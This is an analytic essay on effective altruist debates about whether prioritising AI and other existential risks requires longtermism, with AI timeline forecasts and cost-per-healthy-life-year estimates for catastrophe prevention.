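Nanda's thresholds have a related gap, because he did not estimate how much anyone could reduce the risks. A 1% chance of extinction is worrying, but it justifies spending money only if doing so lowers the risk. When he posted his argument on the Forum as *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”*, a commenter complained that it left out much of what makes existential risk the best thing to work on, rather than one important problem among several. Nanda called this "a fair criticism".

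In a comment on Lifland's post, Alexander questioned who would ever use such a calculation. He argued that ordinary people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages would not compare life-years. A perfect philosopher, he said, would first have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether AI that killed everyone would also do some good by ending animal suffering. He described his own longtermism as the thought that extinction "would be extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths", which is close to Parfit's judgement about the two wars. Lifland replied that if this is a substantial part of why people care about extinction, they should admit it when they ask someone to devote a career to the problem.

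Yglesias gave Lifland a different answer: the whole idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He took AI risk seriously, but he wrote five columns a week and had little to add on it, so more attention from him would not have helped. He also cited a chart showing that new money for catastrophic risks had come on top of spending on global health. His point about columnists is a good one, but he later conceded on Twitter that his reasoning did not apply to choosing a career. It does not apply well to a large funder either. Within a year FTX had collapsed and Berger was explaining that more money for one of Open Philanthropy's portfolios meant less for the other.

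Tweets collected under Lifland's post show that people at Open Philanthropy followed the discussion in 2022. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI grants, thought the best pitch often skips philosophy. But he also thought AI risk is so hard to reduce that spending on it may do more good than bed nets only if future people are counted. According to Lifland, Berger also doubted how much spending could reduce the risk. Moskovitz was less impressed by Lifland's case, because on Lifland's own figures work on catastrophes was still 4 to 20 times better without counting future people.

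### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied in a comment under Alexander's post, about when his book *What We Owe the Future* came out. He said that the definition Alexander had quoted was from 2020, and that he now distinguished longtermism from strong longtermism. In the book he defended only the weaker view, longtermism. He was more confident of it, and thought that for now the two views would usually lead to the same actions. He was unsure whether "longtermism" or "existential risk" would persuade more people, and wanted effective altruists to try both.

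He wrote that "maybe" near-termists and longtermists agree about what to do, but that he personally did not think so. Even if they did agree, this would be "a very fragile state of affairs", which could easily change as more money and attention went to existential risk or as the evidence changed. He still conceded to Alexander that global catastrophic risks were enormously important in the near term, and that a sane world would do far more about them even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

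Longtermists and donors who count only living people could stop agreeing on what to fund as spending grows, because the best opportunities get funded first. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, commented on Lifland's post that people would probably spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the next few decades, and that additional money would then achieve perhaps 10 to 100 times less than the first billion. If the first billion did 20 times as much good per dollar for living people as bed nets, and returns then fell to a hundredth of that, the next dollar would do only a fifth as much good as nets. A donor who counts only the living should then switch to nets, while a longtermist who counts 100 trillion future lives should keep funding work on existential risk.

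MacAskill's larger objection was to promoting a means instead of the goal behind it. People who have learned to care only about a method may keep using it after it stops working, or pursue it in a way that defeats its purpose, while people who care about the goal can change methods when circumstances or evidence change. His example was animal advocates who tell people to eat less meat for their health. Some of those people may eat less beef and more chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many chickens to replace one cow. Campaigners in the 1970s likewise taught environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, which MacAskill considers one of the best clean technologies available.

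He described three ways in which the same thing could happen with AI. First, people who worry only about extinction might ignore the possibility that humans keep control of AI and use it to make bad values permanent, which he thought accounted for much of the value the future could lose. Second, people might decide that the risk is small compared with the enormous benefits AI offers them personally, perhaps even digital immortality. They would then want to speed AI up, a view he said was already common in Silicon Valley. Third, AI progress might slow for a decade, so that the danger no longer seemed near. The people who had raised the alarm would get a bad reputation, and those who had joined because they feared for their own lives would move on to other things, whereas a longtermist would turn to the next most important way of protecting the future.

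Nanda replied that nobody will work on AI risk without first accepting that AI is dangerous, so asking people to accept longtermism as well only adds a step. He thought very few people accept the danger but then choose another problem because they do not care about future generations. He also doubted that spreading concern for the long term would matter much if transformative AI was less than 20 years away.

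Nanda was mainly concerned with how people start working on AI risk, and MacAskill with what they would do if the facts changed, so both could be right. MacAskill's concern matters more for a funder that expects to give away money for decades. But the AI slowdown he worried about has not happened so far, and forecasts have generally moved in a direction that supports Alexander's argument.

### The dispute over 80,000 Hours in 2025

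On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, wrote that AGI by 2030 now seemed plausible, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The version on the organisation's website, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025), gave the date as within the next decade. The organisation had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, and it still aimed to do the most good "over the long term". It changed its plans because of the forecasts and announced no change in its values.

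Zach Groff, who worked on AI full-time and was mostly persuaded of strong longtermism, was disappointed. He commented on Bowerman's announcement that prioritising existential risk seemed to require longtermism, and possibly "fanatical" views, on which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. He thought a central organisation should not stake so much on such views. Robi Rahman replied "No it doesn't!" and quoted Alexander's post. Groff answered that Alexander had been discussing how to motivate people, not how an impartial altruist should rank causes. This is true of the passage Rahman quoted, but Alexander's $30 million example was about ranking causes.

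Michael Dickens, another commenter, wrote that caring about existential risk does not require longtermism, but that making it the top priority probably requires "longtermism or something like it". He argued that work on factory farming looks much more cost-effective in the near term, and that GiveWell's top charities probably do too. Greg Colbourn was not sure this was true of the GiveWell charities. He suggested that a few billion dollars spent on campaigns to pause AI might give the world an extra year, at about a dollar per healthy life-year. That figure assumes that the campaigns would succeed and that everyone would otherwise die.

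Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours defended the decision but did not claim that it would suit someone who cares only about those alive today. She thought the risks from AGI were high enough to put first without fanatical views, though this might require some concern for future beings. Groff found her position reasonable, and his own best guess was also that AI was the most pressing problem. He accepted that existential risk work could be a better use of money than ordinary government spending even without longtermism, but he doubted whether it was better than the best work on global health and animal welfare, which is a much harder test.

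Caring somewhat about future people would not guarantee agreement either. Contractualism is a moral theory on which people should act in ways they can justify to each person affected. The research organisation Rethink Priorities concluded that this theory generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when protecting future people has a higher expected value.

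Groff also wrote that AI timelines had shortened, but that it was not obvious whether the case for AGI being an existential risk had become stronger or weaker. If AI is arriving sooner but is less likely to cause a catastrophe, the danger to people alive today could have risen or fallen.

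## Timelines and the cost of protecting people alive today

We can use arithmetic to answer part of Groff's question about whether shorter timelines strengthen the case for working on AI risk. A donor who cares only about people alive today needs to know roughly when AI might cause a catastrophe, how likely that is, and how much a given donation would reduce that likelihood. Forecasters have written mostly about timing, and most of the dates they predict have moved much closer over ten years.

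### How far the forecasts moved

In May 2016, as Open Philanthropy prepared to make AI a major priority, Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would find a chance of at least 1%. Besides comparing transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, he defined it in more detail. AI would qualify if, for example, it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that changed the world as much as those revolutions did, or if it could do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at about the cost of employing people.

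Karnofsky gave little weight to expert surveys because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Without this forecast, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but he would not have ranked it so highly. The forecast therefore affected Open Philanthropy's priorities two years before it put AI in its longtermist bucket. Open Philanthropy later restated the forecast as at least 10% by 2036 and acknowledged that it was very contentious.

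Cotra's 2020 report, on which Alexander based his argument, estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Part of the change came from a lower threshold. She had pictured a system that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. She now thought automating most machine learning research would be enough, since AI would then improve much faster and soon be able to automate the rest of science. Lowering the threshold in this way makes the forecast date earlier even if the technology is progressing exactly as expected.

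*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, praises most of the report's assumptions but says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". It puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail.

In March 2024, Berger described his own change of mind without giving dates. Some of his colleagues had already thought rapid breakthroughs were likely, so the previous two years had surprised them less than him. He still expected AI's vast effects on society to come "over the next few decades".

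The forecasts from 2026 are much more specific, but many of them are about a different event. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when AI will reach a milestone it calls Automated Coder. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In August the project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

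Its preferred method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median guess is that they now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that this gain doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 100% to 1,900%, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, so the method gives spring 2028. If AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, roughly the lowest figure Kokotajlo takes seriously, the same method gives spring 2030. The forecast therefore depends more on the trend continuing than on the size of the current speedup, and much of the evidence for the trend comes from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own productivity.

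Two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

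Some forecasts have stayed late or moved later. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 AI Impacts survey in which machine-learning researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. That is a much higher bar than Automated Coder, and small changes in wording had moved the answers implausibly far in an earlier survey. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2031 to 2033, after corrections to the model he was using. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

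| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 50% by about 2040 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2059 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | 50% by mid-2028 |
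| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030 |

The clearest change between comparable estimates is at Open Philanthropy, where the stated chance of transformative AI by 2036 rose from at least 10% in 2016 to 35% in Cotra's revision, though some of the rise comes from her lower bar for what counts as transformative. The 2026 forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so the real dates would be later if governments slowed it down.

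### The price of a healthy life-year

A simple formula connects dates to money:

**Cost per healthy life-year = C / (Δp × N × Y)**

C is the amount spent, and Δp is the resulting cut in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone. N is the number of people alive today, about 8.2 billion, and Y is the average number of healthy years they would each lose. The formula excludes people not yet born.

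In March 2024, Open Philanthropy's bar for health grants was about $50 per healthy life-year. Berger explained that each dollar should do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. His March 2025 review did not announce a new bar. To meet the same bar, $1 billion spent on preventing a catastrophe must save 20 million healthy life-years. If the catastrophe would take 40 years from everyone alive today, 328 billion years are at stake, and the spending must lower its probability by about 0.006 percentage points. If everyone would lose only 10 years, the spending must lower the probability by about 0.024 points.

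A crude life table shows how Y depends on the date of the catastrophe. Suppose today's population were spread evenly between ages 0 and 80, and everyone stayed healthy until dying at exactly 80. The average person would then have 40 years left. If the catastrophe came in t years, everyone now older than 80 − t would already have died, and everyone else would lose t fewer years than if it came today. The average loss across everyone alive now would be (80 − t)² / 160 years.

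| Years until catastrophe | Share of today's people still alive | Healthy years lost per person alive today (Y) | Cut in risk that $1 billion must buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 35 | 0.007 points |
| 25 | 69% | 19 | 0.013 points |
| 50 | 38% | 5.6 | 0.043 points |

The world's population is younger than this, which raises Y, and people spend some of their remaining years in poor health, which lowers it. The table's results are also reasonably close to those of a more careful calculation. Using population projections, Shulman and Thornley find that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans alive in 2025. The table gives 77% for a catastrophe ten years away.

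The same reduction in risk is about six times as valuable to people now alive if the catastrophe is 5 years away rather than 50, and not quite twice as valuable if it is 5 years away rather than 25. A date closer than 5 years adds little more value, because the average person would lose 40 years of life in a catastrophe tomorrow, compared with 35 in one 5 years from now.

The date matters this much only if a donor counts only people who exist now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* also describes a view on which the people who matter are those who will exist whatever we do. On that view, a bomb with a 1,000-year timer harms the people it kills, even though none of them has been born yet. Y then stays near 40 however distant the catastrophe, but the generations that extinction would prevent are still given no weight.

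### How much risk does $1 billion remove?

Lewis made his estimate in 2018, when the world had 7.6 billion people. He assumed an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would take 32.5 years from each person on average, or 247 billion life-years in total. He also assumed a 1% risk of extinction from any cause over the century, spread evenly at 1 in 10,000 per year, and that spending $1 billion in a year would remove 1% of that year's risk. Allowing for uncertainty in these inputs, he estimated that the money would save about 330,000 life-years on average.

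Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 gives about $3,000 per life-year, but Lewis reports a mean cost of $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is higher because he averaged the cost over many possible inputs, and the cost per life-year is extremely high in cases where the money achieves little. He concluded that reducing extinction risk is unlikely to be the best buy for someone who counts only existing people, though it still compared well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare. Both figures are far above Open Philanthropy's later bar of $50.

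Other people's assumptions lead to very different answers. The table below is calculated for a catastrophe five years from now, in which 8.2 billion people would each lose 35 years of life.

| Estimate | Risk considered | Cut in risk from $1 billion | Cost per healthy life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Extinction from any cause, 0.01% in one year | 0.00013 points | $2,700 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, cautious figure | AI, 0.1% this century | 0.001 points | $350 |
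| Greaves and MacAskill, low end of expert range | AI, 1% this century | 0.01 points | $35 |
| A commenter on Lewis's post | AI, 10% within 50 years | 0.1 points | $3.50 |

The cut in risk varies by a factor of nearly 800 between the top and bottom rows, while changing the date from 50 years to 5 changed Y by a factor of six. Everyone in the table assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, so almost all of the spread comes from disagreement about how large the risk is. The spread could have been wider if they had also disagreed about how much of the risk money can remove. The 1% is a round guess in every case, and Lewis borrowed his from work on biological risks. A donor who checks only whether AI is likely to arrive soon has examined the best-studied part of the calculation but not the weakest.

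Another commenter had helped build a model at the Centre for Effective Altruism in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower existential risk by one percentage point. At £50,000 per researcher per year, the cost was about £2 per year of healthy life. The commenter later thought it should have been at least 10 to 100 times higher. Even a tenfold increase would change the estimate more than moving the catastrophe from 50 years away to 5.

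When an estimate is close to the $50 bar, the date of the catastrophe can still determine whether the spending meets it. The fund that Lifland discussed in 2022 was willing to pay up to $1 billion to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. That meets the bar if the catastrophe is 5 years away, when the required reduction is 0.007 points, but not if it is 25 years away, when the required reduction is 0.013 points.

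The formula also leaves out disasters that kill many people but not everyone. One commenter argued that these are much more likely than extinction, that the same work often prevents both, and that counting them might make the work ten times as valuable. The argument seems most convincing for pandemics, because a vaccine or a better mask helps against outbreaks of any size. It is less clear for AI, because research on stopping a superhuman system from seizing control may do little to prevent smaller accidents.

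### Less time, more money and more opposition

If human-level AI arrives sooner, more of the risk also falls on people alive today. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to an existential catastrophe, which gives a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about a 2% risk in the first 20 years. Someone who kept Ord's 20% but became certain that human-level AI would arrive within 20 years would put the risk in that period at 20%.

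Assuming the catastrophe kills everyone, the crude life table converts these risks into expected losses. The expected loss for the average person alive today is about 1.1 healthy years on Ord's figures and about six on the shorter timeline. But Groff was right that shorter timelines do not settle the question. If the same person also came to believe that AI had only a 4% chance of going fatally wrong once it arrived, the expected loss would fall back to about 1.2 years.

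A near deadline also makes some spending worth little, such as a scholarship for someone who will start doing research in eight years if the critical period comes in three. But researchers can learn more once they have powerful systems to study. In March 2025, Berger wrote that AI models had become capable enough for researchers to begin testing specific predictions about dangerous behaviour, and he expected the returns to technical safety research to keep growing. Open Philanthropy had held back from funding this research partly because it was disappointed by its earlier grants, and he thought it had been too slow to notice that progress in AI was changing what such grants could achieve.

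A nearer danger attracts more money, which lowers the value of each additional dollar. Under Open Philanthropy's assumption of logarithmic returns, tripling a field's expected funding cuts that value to a third. But a nearer deadline also leaves fewer years for funding to accumulate. A field that receives $500 million a year will spend $15 billion over 30 years but $5 billion over 10, so under that assumption each additional dollar is worth three times as much on the shorter timeline. Annual funding would have to triple to cancel that gain.

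Public attention has brought opposition as well as support. Governments had seemed eager to act in 2023, but Berger reported that they were less interested in AI safety policy in 2024. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing their systems, and opponents of regulation organised an effective lobby. The French government renamed the next international AI safety summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety little attention. Berger had not expected so much resistance, and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by going too far. The events that made the danger seem closer may also have reduced how much each dollar spent on policy grants achieves.

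### What the US government should pay

Shulman and Thornley wanted an argument that a democracy could act on, so they asked how much a government should spend to prevent catastrophes if it gave no weight to future generations. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to accept extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would reject this. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it is based only on what citizens would pay to make their own deaths less likely.

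They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together imply a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. At that rate, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

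Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies put a money value on saving a life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion today. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, which exceeds the cost even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. With the 0.5-point reduction in risk that they consider more realistic, and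 less cautious values for the other inputs, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Much depends on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they support with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that, given what we know, might be ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is about 5% of the decade's risk, and a cut of 0.5 is about 27%. It seems modest to assume that $400 billion would remove 5% of the risk. Averaged over the package, that is about a seventieth of the 1% per $1 billion that Lewis and the others assumed.

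This is also mainly an argument for spending on preventing pandemics, which gets about $300 billion of the $319.6 billion in the detailed estimate behind the $400 billion figure. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and Shulman and Thornley argue that making pandemics of that size a little rarer would alone justify all the pandemic spending. There is no similar record of past AI disasters to support the AI spending.

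Shulman and Thornley's answer differs from Open Philanthropy's mainly because they use a different standard. If the package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $49,000 per American life-year, before discounting. Counting people now alive in other countries lowers the cost to roughly $3,000, or $600 if the cut is 0.5 points. Shulman and Thornley suggest that American medicine should be willing to pay over $100,000 for a year of healthy life, which makes the package cheap by that standard, though it is far too expensive by Open Philanthropy's standard of $50. The AI portion might still meet the $50 standard on its own. To do so, $10 billion of spending would have to lower the risk by about 0.08 points, assuming a catastrophe ten years away that would kill everyone.

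Dates also matter more to a government that discounts the future. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a life saved 50 years from now is worth about a twentieth of one saved in 5 years, and at 3% about a quarter. Separately, fewer of today's citizens would still be alive to benefit in 50 years.

### Bed nets, hens and a ten-year horizon

Barnes (*Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, November 2023) guessed that if only current generations count, reducing the suffering of farmed animals does more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. He reasoned that AI catastrophes are hard to prevent, but admitted that he had not "done the numbers". Ian David Moss replied that the Effective Institutions Project had made rough calculations to rank opportunities. It had found that preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when it considered only the next ten years, but it had not yet included animal welfare.

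Both could be right, since Moss was comparing work on catastrophes with causes such as bed nets. He thought people consider global health the best near-term cause because a respected evaluator that insists on strong evidence recommends it. Donors who drop that requirement and accept very uncertain estimates will find that many other projects look competitive. His result therefore depends on speculative calculations of the kind that near-termists, as Karnofsky described them, tend to distrust.

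The result also depends on what Moss meant by a ten-year horizon, which he did not specify. If it covers every death in the next ten years and counts all the years of life each victim loses, Y is about 35 for a catastrophe halfway through the period. If it counts only the years of life lost within those ten years, Y is less than 5, and $1 billion would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 percentage points to meet the $50 bar.

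The figures Karnofsky used in 2016 allow a rough test of Barnes's guess. If AI risk is 1%, AI work buys a healthy human year for $35, which would buy 3,500 hen-years at one cent each. Someone who counts a hen-year as 1% of a human year, the minimum weight in Open Philanthropy's animal-inclusive worldview, would conclude that the hen campaigns do 35 times as much good. Even at the commenter's figure of $3.50, they would do 3.5 times as much. AI work would match them at $1 per healthy life-year, which is about what Colbourn claimed for campaigns to pause AI.

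The hen figures are a decade old, and campaigners may have won the easiest victories since then. Barnes still seems to be right for donors who give chickens that much weight, but for donors who give them none, the AI work meets the $50 threshold if the risk is 1% and the date is near.

People who worry about animals also have to consider how extinction would affect animals. A commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* argued that animals greatly outnumber people, and that if most of their lives are bad, a disaster that killed them too might be good on balance. Lewis answered that human extinction alone might increase suffering, because farming destroys wild animals' habitats and may reduce their numbers. He considered any such estimate very fragile, and had tried to show only that preventing extinction still has value if future people count for nothing.

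Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to Barnes's guess from the opposite direction. If AI goes well, he wrote, people alive today might gain immortality and much greater intelligence, and their lives might become more than 1,000 times better. If the value lost by dying in an AI catastrophe were 1,000 times larger, the cost per healthy life-year on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures would fall from $350 to 35 cents, and AI work would be more cost-effective than the hen campaigns even if a hen-year were worth 1% of a human one. Greenblatt acknowledged that this depends heavily on how quickly such gains stop adding value. He also thought that, depending on the moral view, speeding up AI might then do more for people now alive than making it safer, because everyone who dies before it arrives would miss those benefits.

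## Claire Zabel's memo and Tom Barnes's objection

Barnes's guess about farmed animals was a small part of a November 2023 post in which he complained that effective altruists had stopped talking about longtermism and started talking about global catastrophic risks. He suspected they had done it for appearances. One of his examples was a memo by Claire Zabel, who had led Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-growth team, since renamed. Barnes and Zabel agreed that the new language would probably attract more people, but they disagreed about why organisations were adopting it and whether recruiters may offer people a reason that isn't the recruiters' own main one.

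Zabel wrote the memo in July 2022 for people attending a retreat, and published it on the Effective Altruism Forum the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023). She drew on her experience running the team, but presented the argument as her own hypothesis, not Open Philanthropy's position. Before publishing, she edited the memo lightly and added remarks in square brackets. She thought parts of it were out of date, but had become more confident in most of its conclusions.

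### Starting with the risk

The memo's subtitle describes effective altruism and longtermism as "not a crux for saving the world". A crux is a belief that would change someone's conclusion if they gave it up. Many of Zabel's readers had started with effective altruism, then considered arguments about the far future, and only then decided to work on existential risk. By 2022 she thought that helping humanity through the arrival of transformative technology was probably the most important thing anyone could do, and that this conclusion no longer depended on effective altruism or longtermism.

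Most recruiting still followed the same route. Zabel asked her readers to imagine waking up in 2022 with no memory of how their movement had developed, and then hearing the arguments that existential risks might be imminent. She thought they would try to convince people directly that the risks were large and close, rather than first teaching them effective altruism and the philosophy of the far future.

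Zabel worried that the longer route was losing capable people who found it too utilitarian or philosophical, or who did not like the culture. Like Lifland, she also thought the word "longtermism" misleadingly suggested distant concerns. Her alternative message was that you and the people you love might die because a small group is being reckless with technology, and that trying to prevent this is good and noble. She pointed out that many of the most popular stories are about saving the world.

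Zabel cited Nanda and Alexander, who had made similar arguments, but she was more interested than they were in people whose motives have little to do with effective altruism. Such people already do much of the good in global health and farm animal welfare, and she saw no reason why existential risk should be different.

Zabel thought her advice would have been worth trying ten years earlier, but the case for it would have been much weaker because the risks then seemed less likely to arise soon or at all. Since 2012, AI had overtaken people at many more tasks, and the public had noticed. More reputable experts had warned about AI. COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to take seriously, and respected institutions had handled it worse than many people expected. She added that Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine may have made people used to sudden upheaval. In a note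 from 2023, she wrote that progress in AI now seemed more important than everything else she had listed.

Much of this list is about what the public was ready to believe rather than how large the danger was. Progress in AI affects both, so it is hard to say whether Zabel was responding to new evidence about the danger or to a more receptive public. She probably did not need to separate the two to give advice about recruiting.

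Zabel expected the old approach, in which recruiters began with effective altruism, to work less well over time. If timelines came to seem very short, it would sound out of touch. Some newcomers had also felt let down when a movement that had seemed to offer an accessible way to be a good person turned out to be elitist in places and far from its roots. Effective altruists who worked on global health and animals complained that colleagues focused on existential risk were damaging their reputations and filling up the movement's conferences. Zabel thought separate brands might help both groups.

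The strongest counterargument Zabel could think of was that she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by the idea of existential risk alone. She added that this had seemed truer in 2022 than in 2023. A surprisingly large share had come from effective altruism, even allowing for the effort spent recruiting there. This is evidence for the counterargument, but it doesn't show how well recruiting people through existential risk alone would have worked with the same effort.

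Some of the people who discussed the draft with Zabel particularly wanted those working on transformative technology to have altruistic and cosmopolitan values. Others thought "existential risk" was itself too broad and preferred to recruit directly for AI safety or biosecurity. David Nash, who commented on the memo, agreed with this second group. He thought experienced professionals in particular care more about their own field than about existential risk in general.

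Zabel suggested moving a medium-sized share of the effort spent recruiting for effective altruism elsewhere for a few years, not ending that recruitment. She thought "longtermism" was a useful word that people were stretching too far. She also did not believe that preventing existential catastrophe would always serve longtermist or effective altruist goals. For example, the wellbeing of digital minds might come to seem more important than preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals, and the two aims might conflict. Recruits who cared only about existential risk would then be less useful to her than recruits who shared her values. She considered this a real drawback, but not a large enough one to change her advice.

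### Was it public relations?

Barnes called his post "Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift" and said he was "pretty uncertain". Besides the memo and the new name of Zabel's team, he cited two charitable funds. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, had named a new fund "Risk and Resilience" and said its goal was to reduce global catastrophic risks. The Longtermism Fund, which it had run with the grantmaker Longview, had become the Emerging Challenges Fund. Barnes guessed that concern about public relations explained almost all of these changes. He also listed longtermist work that the new label doesn't cover, and wondered why anyone who accepted the new argument would still give to global health.

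Zabel replied two days later that public relations was not her main reason. She pointed out that she had written and shared the first draft in the summer of 2022. FTX collapsed that November, so the memo cannot have been an attempt to escape the scandal. The date does not rule out public relations in a wider sense, though, because the whole memo is about which message attracts people.

Her other explanation is a better answer to Barnes. She wrote that people doing outreach had often been trying to interest others in global catastrophic risks or AI all along but, because of how the movement had developed, had kept using words that described this less accurately than the new label did. She added that shorter AI timelines had since moved her "substantially" towards preferring "GCR" to "longtermism", because more people now wanted to talk about catastrophic risks or AI in particular.

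That links timelines to vocabulary more directly than anything in Open Philanthropy's official explanation, but Zabel was speaking for herself. She explained why she preferred "GCR" to "longtermism", but not why she preferred it to "existential risk", the phrase at the centre of her memo. Jaime Sevilla had suggested a reason in a comment on the memo. He thought that "existential risk" carried unnecessary assumptions about humanity's long-term future, and that Shulman and Thornley had shown how to reach most of the same conclusions without them.

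Michael Townsend, a researcher at Giving What We Can, denied that the organisation had renamed the cause for public relations reasons. He said that arguments like Zabel's had been a large part of the motivation. Some donors, he explained, support the cause to safeguard future generations, while others think the risk over the next few decades is large enough, and easy enough to reduce, that working on it is the best way to help people alive today. Giving What We Can wanted a name that covered both reasons, and would still recommend charities that made sense only to a longtermist. Townsend's defence of the new name is more credible because he found longtermism very compelling and had been disappointed to see people move away from it.

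Giving What We Can's own pages support him only in part. *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, by Townsend and Alana Horowitz Friedman, explains that the page was renamed from "Safeguarding the long-term future" to better reflect the causes and organisations they now recommend. But it still tells readers that these risks are largest in scale when one considers future generations, and that someone who gives future people less weight might be less interested. It offers little to persuade a donor who cares only about people alive today.

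The money also stayed close to longtermism. According to Giving What We Can's *April news*, the Risks and Resilience Fund divided its donations between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. In 2026, Giving What We Can's website menu listed both "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Existential Risk", with the second described as "Protect future generations".

Townsend also explained that Giving What We Can had stopped managing communications for the Longtermism Fund so that it could evaluate Longview's grants more independently. That explains why it left the fund, but not why the fund's name changed, so Barnes's suspicion about that example remains unanswered.

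A technical AI safety researcher who posts as Vanessa, and who is not a longtermist, objected to the phrase "PR concerns". She took it to imply that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophic risk was for outsiders. In an earlier comment on Zabel's memo, she wrote that she values herself and the people around her far more than strangers, and that the main case for preventing AI risk is that "otherwise we are all going to die". She thinks a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad as extinction, so she disagrees with Parfit about the two wars. She was happy to recruit talented people who joined for almost any reason, including that they found the mathematics interesting.

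Barnes asked Vanessa whether she thought an impartial altruist with almost no belief in longtermism would do more good by donating to AI work than to global health or animal charities. She said yes, and added that the work should also appeal to people who are not impartial, since anything that kills most of humanity will kill most of whatever group they care about. She gave no calculation, but her reply shows that at least some people in the field found the case for AI work convincing without a disguised longtermist argument.

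### Which message was less honest?

Barnes thought it was generally wrong to persuade people to do something by giving them one reason when your own reason is different and you aren't open about it. If organisations had changed their language without changing their motives, he wrote, this "feels somewhat deceptive". The speed of the change also disoriented him. In 2022 effective altruists had enthusiastically promoted longtermism around the launch of MacAskill's book, and a year later they seemed to be disowning the word without admitting it.

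Barnes was right that organisations had explained little. Open Philanthropy did not publish the footnote giving its reasons until the following March. Zabel's memo had been public since June, but it recommended a change in outreach and was explicitly unofficial.

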